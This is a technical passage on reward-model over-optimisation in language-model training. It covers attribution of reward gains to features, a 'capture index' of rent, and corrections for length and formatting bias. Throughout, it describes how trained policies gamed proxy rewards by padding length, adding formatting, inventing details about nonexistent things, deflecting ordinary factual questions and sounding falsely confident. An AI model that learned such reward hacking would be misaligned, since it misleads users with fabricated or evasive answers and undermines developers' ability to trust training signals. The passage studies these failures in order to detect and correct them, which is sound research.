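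Du and colleagues' run fits the third explanation well. Adding the directions of the amplified features to the untrained model's activations, in place of a prompt, produced about as many wrapped answers as training had. A feature that the policy merely lacked should also stop contributing once nearly every answer has it. When the researchers restarted training from an apparent plateau and ran 2,000 more steps, the wrapper rate reached 98.3%, and the share of correct answers, ignoring the wrapper, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. If the wrapper rate at the restart was still 53.3%, averaging over the two orders of change assigns 15.9 points of this second gain to the wrapper and 8.2 to correctness, which makes correctness 34% of the gain, up from about 7% of the first gain. The wrapper could then add almost nothing more, because nearly every answer already had it.

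"Lacked" usually means that the starting policy rarely wrote the feature, not that it couldn't. In a related model, the same researchers found 29 problems that the trained version solved but the untrained version got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token. The untrained version solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

A score labelled as one feature can mostly reflect another. Sahoo and Shenk measured how lawyerly their model's answers looked by combining citations, legal terms and word count into a score between 0 and 1, which rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training. When their formula is applied to the average changes, without the final step that squeezes the score into its range, length accounts for about 97% of the rise. An attribution that listed only "lawyerly style" would have credited style with reward that was almost entirely due to length.

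### Attributing the gold reward as well

The first two explanations predict the same proxy attribution, so separating them takes a second attribution, of the gold reward. The analyst applies the same deletions to the same responses from both policies and scores them with the gold model, on the standardised scale. Let $C_k^{p}$ be feature $k$'s contribution to the proxy gain and $C_k^{g}$ its contribution to the gold gain. The difference is the feature's contribution to the rise in rent:

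$$R_k=C_k^{p}-C_k^{g}$$

Regression works the same way, with gold reward in place of proxy reward as the outcome. With invented numbers, in standard deviations:

| | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question first | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Bold text and lists | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Remainder | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The feature that accounts for 60% of the gain in reward-model score almost entirely reflects real improvement in quality. Bold text and lists account for much less of the gain, but for two-thirds of the part that doesn't reflect better quality. Ranking features by their share of the total gain would therefore have flagged the wrong feature for reward hacking.

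The conclusion can also depend on how much the analyst deletes. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed only headers and bold text, the gold score fell by 0.139 more than the proxy score, so the proxy under-rewarded these features on this test. When they also removed list markers, the proxy score fell by 0.269 more than the gold score, so the proxy over-rewarded formatting as a whole. An analyst who ran only the first test would have missed that headers and bold text belong to an over-rewarded group. However, half-formatted text and merged list lines may explain part of the reversal.

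### Rent and the capture index

The level of rent, $\rho=z_p-z_g$, depends on the reference responses used for standardising, so the useful quantity is the change since the start of training, called excess rent. To express excess rent as a share of the proxy gain, Wang, Du and colleagues define the capture index:

$$\mathrm{CI}=1-\frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

An index of 0 means that gold reward rose as much as proxy reward, and a negative index means that gold reward rose more. An index of 1 means that gold reward did not change, and an index above 1 means that it fell.

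Like any share of a small gain, the index is unreliable when the proxy gain is below the researchers' minimum of 0.25 standard deviations. If the proxy gain is 0.10 ± 0.05 and the gold gain is 0.05 ± 0.05, the index could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Some capture is normal, because selecting on an imprecise proxy partly selects for noise. If the scores are normally distributed, this study's correlation of about 0.71 between proxy and gold reward implies an index of 0.29 while gold reward is still rising. The study's best-of-n experiments gave indices of 0.24 to 0.37 at a divergence of 4 nats. An index of 0.3 can therefore come from an imprecise reward model, without any exploitation.

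An index for the whole run can also obscure what happened late in it. Suppose that by step 300 the proxy has gained 1.0 and gold reward has gained 0.9, and that by step 600 the proxy's total gain is 1.5 while gold reward's is still 0.9. The index is 0.10 at step 300 and 0.40 at step 600. Computed only between those steps, it is 1, because the proxy rose by 0.5 and gold reward did not rise at all. Over-optimisation is a claim about continued training, so the index for the latest stretch is the relevant one.

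### How much of the gain was rent

Wang, Du and colleagues paired a Qwen3 policy and a Llama 3.2 policy with each of two proxy reward models, one from each family. All four models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, which also labelled the proxies' training pairs. With equal data the Qwen proxy was more accurate, so the researchers trained it on 3,000 pairs and the Llama proxy on 20,000. Both then agreed with the gold labels on 79.8% of held-out pairs. Each of the four pairings had three runs of 600 steps.

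| Policy | Reward model | Capture index at step 600 | Mean length at step 600 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 420 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 308 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 553 |

Between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was therefore rent, which is more than imprecision alone would produce. In one run with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while proxy reward kept rising. By the definition used here, the later part of that run was over-optimisation, even though the answers did not get measurably worse.

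Gold reward fell from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations in any pairing. The researchers smoothed the curves before measuring the fall, because the highest of many noisy readings tends to exceed the true peak. In simulations with no real fall, they measured a fall of 0.09 without smoothing and 0.02 with it. They attribute the plateau in gold reward to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a penalty one-fifth as strong, gold reward fell by 0.067, while with stronger penalties it fell by 0.007 or less.

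Gains contained less rent when the reward model was trained on more comparisons. With best-of-64 sampling, the average index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Whether the policy and reward model came from the same family mattered much less. Responses had 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more rent when scored by a reward model from their own family, but this difference existed before any selection, so it nearly cancels when the gain is calculated. Under reinforcement learning at 4 nats, the index differed between same-family and cross-family pairings by 0.002, with a 95% interval of −0.100 to 0.101.

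The two Llama policies had the highest indices under both reward models. The researchers think Llama was weaker to begin with and had less real quality to gain from training. A high index can therefore result from a small gold gain as much as from an easily exploited reward model.

### Which features carried the rent

To find the sources of the excess rent, Wang, Du and colleagues applied their eight deletion rules to the final policies' responses. They divided the average rent that each deletion removed by the average excess rent:

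| Policy | Reward model | All eight rules | Formatting alone | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 30% | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen | Llama | 6% | at most 4% | 30% |
| Llama | Qwen | 12% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama | Llama | 9% | at most 4% | 22% |

Formatting's share can exceed the combined share of all eight rules because some other features have negative shares. Closing summaries have a negative share in most pairings, since the gold models reward them more than the proxies do. Yet summaries were the strongest marker of high-rent responses in the search for candidate features, so a feature can often accompany rent without causing it. The shares also count all the formatting in the final answers, including any that the starting policy would have used anyway, so they measure rent found in the text and not strictly each feature's contribution to the rise in rent.

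Formatting was thus a concentrated source of rent for the same policy under one reward model but contributed hardly any under the other. Under the Llama reward model, lists of outside resources contributed more rent than formatting did, about 5% with either policy. The general assumption that reward models over-reward formatting would have been wrong for half of these runs.

Formatting's share of the excess rent also changed during training, from −20% at step 100 to 35% at step 600 with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model. At step 100 the gold models still rewarded the formatting more than the proxy did, so an analyst would have been right to call it an improvement. The −20% figure is imprecise, because excess rent was small at that step and dividing by it magnifies errors. Best-of-n sampling produced no rent from formatting, which suggests that the policies had to learn the kind of formatting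 that the proxy over-rewards.

Public models show the same shift in behaviour. The researchers ran their detectors on successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The share of responses with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively, when developers trained the models on preference comparisons. It stayed flat in the final stage, which used rewards that a program can verify. Without proxy and gold scores for these models, we can't tell whether the added formatting improved the responses or only raised their reward. The rise is therefore a reason to test formatting, but it doesn't establish reward hacking.

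### Working out the length contribution

To estimate the length shares, the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at the same checkpoint from three runs that differed only in their seed. They subtracted the three-run average from each score and each log length, then fitted a slope to what was left.

For the Qwen policy under the Llama reward model, proxy reward rose by 0.15 standard deviations per unit of log length and gold reward by 0.05. One unit means an answer about 2.7 times as long. Mean length grew from 218 to 847 tokens, an increase of $\ln(847/218)\approx 1.36$ units, so the contributions are roughly

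$$\text{proxy: }1.36\times 0.15\approx 0.20,\qquad \text{gold: }1.36\times 0.05\approx 0.07,\qquad \text{rent: }1.36\times(0.15-0.05)\approx 0.14$$

Longer answers were somewhat better, but the reward model gave length about three times as much credit as the gold models did. Two-thirds of the reward associated with length was therefore rent, compared with 43% of this pairing's whole gain. Length fits both of the first two explanations.

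The study's own figure of 30% uses the change in average log length, which can differ a lot from the log of the ratio of averages. For example, if two answers of 20 and 416 tokens, with a mean of 218, both grew to 847, average log length would rise by 2.2, while the log of the ratio of averages would be only 1.36. The 0.14 therefore only illustrates the method and may understate the rent considerably.

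Gold reward fell slightly with length for the Llama policies, by 0.05 and 0.07 per unit. The researchers conjecture that these policies added padding, while the Qwen policies added detail. All of these slopes are correlations. A run that wrote longer answers to a prompt may also have used more formatting, so the length shares overlap with those from the deletion rules.

### Fabrication, deflection and agreement with the user

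Wang, Du and colleagues put their 300 questions about nonexistent things to the policies, along with 300 factual questions with known answers. The table gives the shares of responses before and after training:

| | Invents details about nonexistent things | Gives no answer to a factual question | Answers it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy before training | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| After training with the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% | 35% |
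| After training with the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama policy before training | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| After training with the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| After training with the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The reward models' scores explain much of this difference. On the starting policies' responses, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above an admission of uncertainty, while the gold models scored them 0.80 to 1.12 below. The Llama reward model gave the Qwen policy's invented details no such advantage, and after training it scored them 0.47 to 0.59 lower. Policies trained with it learned to tell the user how to look something up. That is a sensible reply to a question about a law that doesn't exist, but these policies gave it to ordinary questions as well.

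According to the study, the policies under the Qwen reward model learned to fabricate. This slightly overstates the change, because they already fabricated in 83% and 95% of cases before this training, and the feature shifted by only 14 and 5 percentage points. The larger change was the move to deflection under the Llama reward model. A probe that measured only fabrication would have recorded that move as a success.

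The result was different for agreement with a mistaken user. Each factual question appeared first without a hint, then with one that suggested the wrong answer, cast doubt on the right answer or suggested the right answer. The gold models scored responses that adopted the wrong answer 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than other responses. The proxies scored both groups about equally, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion therefore carried 0.37 to 1.37 more rent. Even so, the tendency to follow wrong suggestions stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level in every pairing.

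The covariance law predicts this, because training responds only to the proxy reward, and agreeing added almost nothing to a response's score. High rent suggests that the reward model misses a fault, but the fault spreads only if it also raises the score or is correlated with something that does. Since the frequency of agreement hardly changed, it could not have contributed much to the reward gain or the excess rent. An attribution of the gain would not reveal it, although it was a serious flaw in the policy both before and after training. The researchers conjecture that it would grow under a reward model that scored agreement higher.

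### A reward made only of surface features

Over-rewarding was certain from the start in Sahoo and Shenk's legal model, because the score had no term for correctness. They scored answers on counts of citations (weight 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3). They standardised each count against the starting model's answers and limited it to three standard deviations. The score rose by about 2.2 points with almost no change in true reward, so the capture index was close to 1.

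Because the formula is known, length's part of the gain can be estimated. The paper's figures imply a standard deviation of about 67 words for the starting answers. Mean length rose by 86 words, or 1.3 standard deviations, which at a weight of 0.3 contributes about 0.4 points. The other 1.8 points of the 2.2-point gain must have come from citations and legal terms. This split is approximate because the change in length comes from test questions and the total gain comes from training.

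Most of the harm came from length, however, because longer responses left no room for the required "Yes" or "No" at the end. A feature that accounts for less than a fifth of the gain can therefore do more harm than the features that account for the rest. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer. Retesting it with a higher limit on response length would show whether it had.

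Even the statement that true reward stayed flat depends on scoring missing answers as 0. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. On the 320 test questions, the model began with 50.0% right and 40.0% wrong, an average of 0.10, and ended with 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, an average of about 0.04. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but true reward hardly moved because the share of wrong answers fell by nearly as much. A gold reward that scores missing answers as 0 can therefore hide a large drop in accuracy.

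The paper also offers a measure for cases where proxy and true reward have no common scale. Its Regret Gap is

$$\mathrm{RG}_t=\big[\bar r_p(t)-\bar r_p(0)\big]-\alpha\big[\bar r_t(t)-\bar r_t(0)\big]$$

Here $\bar r_p$ and $\bar r_t$ are the smoothed proxy and true rewards. The constant $\alpha$ converts true reward into proxy units. It is fitted by regression on the first tenth of training, on the assumption that the two rewards rise together at that stage. In this run, however, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The conversion is therefore unreliable, and so is the final gap of 1.10. Standardising both rewards on a fixed set of reference responses avoids the problem. The experiment used only one seed and one set of weights, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

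### When the gain is spread over many features

A policy can be over-optimised even when its gain is spread across many features. If a reward model over-rewards 20 features by 0.02 standard deviations each, the policy collects 0.40 standard deviations of rent, although no single feature looks suspicious. The capture index needs no feature list and would detect this, so it is worth calculating whether or not the gain is concentrated.

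The rent study is mostly a case of this kind. The shares for length and for all eight rules add up to 52% of the excess rent for the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, and to between 26% and 36% for the other three pairings. These sums are too high if length and formatting overlap. So roughly half to three-quarters of the excess rent, at least, came from something else. The fabrication and deflection results suggest that some of it came from what the answers claimed, which no deletion rule could remove.

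Wang, Zhang and colleagues' runs with edited reward models are a stronger warning. In those runs, the listed features implied that rent had fallen slightly, when it had risen. An analyst who read only the feature contributions would have concluded that the edits had done no harm.

### How far to trust the gold reward

Every judgement of over-optimisation here depends on the gold reward, which in the rent study is a pair of models. Wang, Du and colleagues found that the two models' scores correlated at 0.925 and that the models agreed on 91.4% of 444 test pairs. Two Gemma 4 judges, from a family that supplied none of the policies or reward models, agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of those pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87.0% of the pairs where it reached a decision, or about 79% if each abstention counts as half an agreement.

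The researchers also checked for specific biases. The shorter response won 55.6% of the preference pairs, so the gold reward did not simply favour long answers. The Qwen-based gold model scored Qwen responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one did, a small difference compared with the excess rent.

These checks make a large error in the gold reward unlikely, but they test it on a general mix of responses. A gold model could agree with other judges on 86% of ordinary pairs and still over-reward one feature that becomes common only late in training. Its error on that feature would count as real quality, and the capture index would be too low. A more direct test would compare gold scores with human judgements on pairs of the final policy's responses that differ only in the suspected feature.

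The gold models labelled the proxies' training data, so rent in this study measures how badly the proxies copied the gold models. It doesn't count any mistakes the proxies learned from the gold models. The original experiments by Gao and colleagues have the same limitation.

A gap between the gold model's scores and people's judgments is harder to rule out when the proxy models share the gold model's ancestry. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold model is a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on readers' votes for stories, and the proxies come from the same family and are trained on its labels. The paper acknowledges that part of the advantage it measures could reflect agreement with the gold model and not with people. It proposes comparing the gold model with the model it was fine-tuned from, on human-written stories and on policy responses from early and late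 in training. It adds that even if the two agreed, this would not establish what human readers think of the stories.

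## Repeating the attribution after a correction

Once an attribution has shown that a reward model over-rewards a feature, developers can correct the reward and train the policy again. Training still favours whatever scores well, so once the corrected feature no longer raises the score, the policy may gain more of its reward from another. A new attribution therefore has to cover the whole feature list, not just the corrected one.

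### Why another feature can rise

The covariance law shows how this happens. Suppose length and confident tone each have a variance of 1 within prompts and a correlation of −0.5, because hedging adds words. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.8 per unit of confidence. With $\kappa=0.5$, removing the reward for length has this effect:

| | Shift, original reward | Contribution | Shift, corrected reward | Contribution |
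|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Confident tone | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gain | | 0.42 | | 0.32 |

Each unit of confidence adds 0.8 to the reward-model score in both runs. Confidence rises more in the second run because the reward for length no longer favours long, hedged answers.

If the correlation were +0.5 instead, the correction would reduce the shift in confidence from 0.65 to 0.40, assuming $\kappa$ stays the same. But removing a reward also narrows the spread of scores, here from a standard deviation of 1.56 to 0.80, and some training algorithms compensate for this. For example, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in its standard form, divides rewards by their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. Full compensation would raise $\kappa$ to about 0.98 and the shift in confidence to 0.78, which is larger than before the correction.

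### A length penalty that cost accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives this problem its name and demonstrates it in a trained policy. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies with each value, for 600 steps. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest one:

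| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the rate of sycophantic answer changes did not differ significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

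The researchers explain the rise in confident wording by saying that a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models favour confidence. If so, confident wording would account for more of the reward. But it could also have risen only because hedges use tokens, without adding anything to the reward model's own score. The researchers report changes in features, not the features' contributions to the score, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. Estimating the contribution of confident wording in both sets of responses would distinguish them.

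The drop in accuracy may have another cause. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the model answer correctly.

Correlations in existing responses suggest which other features to watch, but they don't show how those features will change. The same researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people asking whether they had behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. This suggested that a length penalty could increase sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs.

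### Why a test on existing responses can miss the problem

Developers often check a correction on a fixed set of responses. The basic correction that *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses fits a regression of the score on the features in such a set, then subtracts the target feature's term:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On that set, the new coefficient for feature $i$ is exactly zero and the other coefficients stay the same, so the correction is certain to pass a test on feature $i$ there. However, the trained policy writes different responses, in which the features may have different correlations and coefficients.

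The paper sorts the possible outcomes by what happens to true reward and to the other unwanted features after training:

| True reward | Other unwanted features unchanged | Other unwanted features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

It then proves that a fixed test set cannot always distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. The proof constructs four starting policies that lead to these four outcomes with the same reward model, correction and test data. Any score calculated from the test data is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the data include each response's true reward. The proof shows that the test can fail, but not how often it does. Measuring true reward and the other features in the trained policies'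 responses does distinguish the four outcomes.

The classification is stricter than necessary for an attribution because it counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease, which would often be welcome. An analyst needs to know whether that feature's contribution grew, and whether the growth was rent.

Overcorrection has two possible causes, which the researchers distinguish by applying only part of the correction. If subtracting half of $g_i\phi_i$ improves true reward, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction improves it, the correction probably removed something useful, such as the detail that comes with longer answers.

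They also re-tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, this reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses pooled together. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest of the five reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher after the correction, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of them.

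There is little evidence on other published corrections. Of 30 works in the researchers' survey, five had at least one setting in which true reward fell. Another 12 reported that the policy improved but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction changed the policy's true reward.

### Biases that a linear correction can remove

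In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for five biases: length, confident wording, answer position, sycophancy and resemblance to a particular language model's style. Three of the models were from the Skywork family, one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model based on DeBERTa.

A test for length bias compared incorrect answers to mathematics problems with two versions of the correct answers, a concise one averaging 171 words and a wordy one averaging 477. The older model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one far more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and this correction may have gone too far.

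To test the effect of confidence, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase than with it. When the correct answer contained the phrase, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. One of the five is the reward model from the length-penalty experiment, which makes it more plausible that confidence earned reward there.

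The correction starts with pairs that differ in one attribute. The researchers average the reward model's final activations over each side of the pairs, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, which they remove from every activation vector $h$:

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Because the score is $w\cdot h+b$, the correction subtracts $(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$ from it. On responses that already exist, it reduces the reward gain by

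$$(w\cdot p)\;p\cdot(\bar h_1-\bar h_0)$$

which is the contribution an attribution would assign to that direction. If $w\cdot p$ is 0.5 and the mean activation along $p$ rose by 0.6 in training, the correction removes 0.30 of the old gain. This doesn't predict the next policy's gain, because new training will change the activations in other directions too.

The method substantially reduced the biases for length, confidence and position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the correction for confidence, the reward models gave higher scores to direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and to hedged answers on questions they ranked incorrectly. The length direction is less certain to measure only length, because a language model wrote the longer versions.

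The correction worked poorly on sycophancy and model style. Fein and colleagues think these biases depend on context and overlap with other properties, so a single direction cannot capture them. Agreeing with a user, for example, is a fault only when the user is wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares several authors with Fein and colleagues' study, re-tested the method under best-of-n and found that it improved true reward for four of the five reward models.

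### What two corrections measured after training

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the weights of the score head and leave the activations alone. Their method, BiasReducer, finds a direction $C_a$ that varies with an attribute such as length, then reduces the weight vector's component along it:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

The method uses the $\lambda$ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points. For each new set of responses, it ranks seven attributes by how strongly they affect the scores and combines edits for up to four of them.

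To see how the edits affected policies, the researchers trained two models with GRPO against RM-Mistral-7B, with and without the edits. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 held-out prompts:

| Policy and training reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily wordy | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Original reward model | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
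| Edited reward model | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Original reward model | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Edited reward model | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edits prevented most or all of the increase in wordiness, and judged quality was about the same or better. The result for sycophancy is weaker because the difference between 8% and 4% is only four responses. The judge also looked for unsupported confidence, but Liu and colleagues do not report the result. That is the most important omission, given what happened under the length penalty.

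CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, finds the neurons in a reward model whose activations correlate most strongly with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the prompt. It then sets these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values. The researchers used the corrected reward models to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

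They measured all five features in the policies' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations. The table gives the means for Gemma 2 9B trained with a 2-billion-parameter reward model, leaving out repeated words, which hardly changed:

| Training reward | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,323 | 7.80 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
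| Original reward model | 1,538 | 8.62 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| Fixed length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| Smooth length curve removed | 1,446 | 8.40 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| CIRM | 1,511 | 7.85 | 0.49 | 20.1 |

Exclamation marks became more common under both corrections that targeted only length, but this is weak evidence of substitution. The averages are small and come from only 80 conversations, and the same corrections did not increase exclamation marks with a second reward model.

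CIRM avoided that increase, but its corrections were mostly weak. It prevented nearly all of the rise in paragraph breaks, but only about 12% of the rise in length and 17% of the rise in bold text. With the second reward model, it barely changed any of the features. A weak correction puts little pressure on a policy to switch to other features, so avoiding the increase is not strong evidence that CIRM prevents substitution.

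The CIRM study checked quality more broadly than BiasReducer's evaluation, using two benchmarks judged by language models and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives common false answers. TruthfulQA scores rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of four settings and fell by 0.3 in the other. BiasReducer's evaluation used one judge and did not separately test factual accuracy. Neither study systematically measured a feature outside its correction list, and neither attributed the new policy's reward gain to individual features.

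### Two length results that seem to disagree

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* introduces a modified reward called Group Relative Reward Rescaling. It raised a model's score by 15.6 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult requests, with almost no change in response length. In the rent study, however, a plain length penalty lowered the judged win rate from 0.666 to 0.604.

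A plain length penalty subtracts the same amount for each extra unit of length, however good the answer is. Rescaling multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the answer's length relative to other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a good answer scores 1.0 before correction, a poor one scores 0.1, and each could be shortened. If the penalty for the extra length is 0.2, shortening either answer gains 0.2. If the extra length multiplies the reward by 0.8, shortening gains 0.2 for the good answer but only 0.02 for the poor one, so a policy gains less by writing short, poor answers. Rescaling needs positive scores, because multiplying −2 by 0.8 gives −1.6, which would reward the extra length.

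The two changes in quality also have different baselines. The Arena-Hard gain compares a model before and after training, while the win rates compare models trained with and without a penalty. A policy could improve greatly over its starting point and still be worse than it would have been without length control. For rescaling, the comparison equivalent to the win rates is with a policy trained using ordinary GRPO.

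The models, reward signals and judges also differed. The rent study's policies were much smaller. Longer answers from its Qwen policy were slightly better, so shortening them could have removed useful detail. Judges may also favour length, and the same correction can look harmful or helpful depending on whether the measure controls for it. In the CIRM experiments, the fixed length penalty lowered Gemma's ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.2% to 50.0%, but raised its length-controlled win rate from 58.8% to 61.5%.

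To compare the methods fairly, one would train the same starting policy with each, against the same reward model and to the same mean length, and use an uncorrected run as the baseline. Repeating the attribution would then show which features had replaced length in each case.

### The before-and-after procedure

The comparison needs responses from the starting policy, the policy trained on the original reward, and the policy trained on the corrected reward.

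1. Sample all three on the same held-out prompts, with the same settings and length limit. Repeat the training with several seeds and, if possible, a starting policy from another model family, since the outcome can depend on the starting policy.
2. Put the rewards on one scale. For a penalty or an edit to an existing reward model, divide both sets of scores by the original model's reference standard deviation, and report how much the correction changed the spread. A retrained reward model needs its own standardisation on the same reference responses.
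3. Attribute both gains over the full feature list with the same method. Measure each feature's price again, because the correction may have changed more than its target.
4. Compare the remainders. If the remainder has grown, search for new features in pairs of responses from the two trained policies that have similar quality but different corrected scores.
5. Measure quality with an evaluator that played no part in designing or tuning the correction.

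With invented numbers, in the original reward model's standard deviations, the result might be:

| | Original reward | After correcting length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Formatting | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Confident tone | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Remainder | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reward gain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gain according to the evaluator | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The correction removed most of length's contribution, and correctness also contributed less. Confident tone and the remainder contributed more, as did formatting by a small amount, and these increases equalled the total decrease. Rent increased from 0.45 to 0.50. Someone who checked only length would have judged the correction a success, and even checking every listed feature would not have revealed the 0.15 rise in the remainder.

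The choice of evaluator could reverse that judgement. If developers had tuned the correction with a judge that also gave confident answers higher scores, it might have measured the second gain as 0.60 instead of 0.40. Rent would then appear to have fallen to 0.30, because the judge's quality score would include the extra confidence. Using an answer key, or human raters who check the facts, would make this error less likely.
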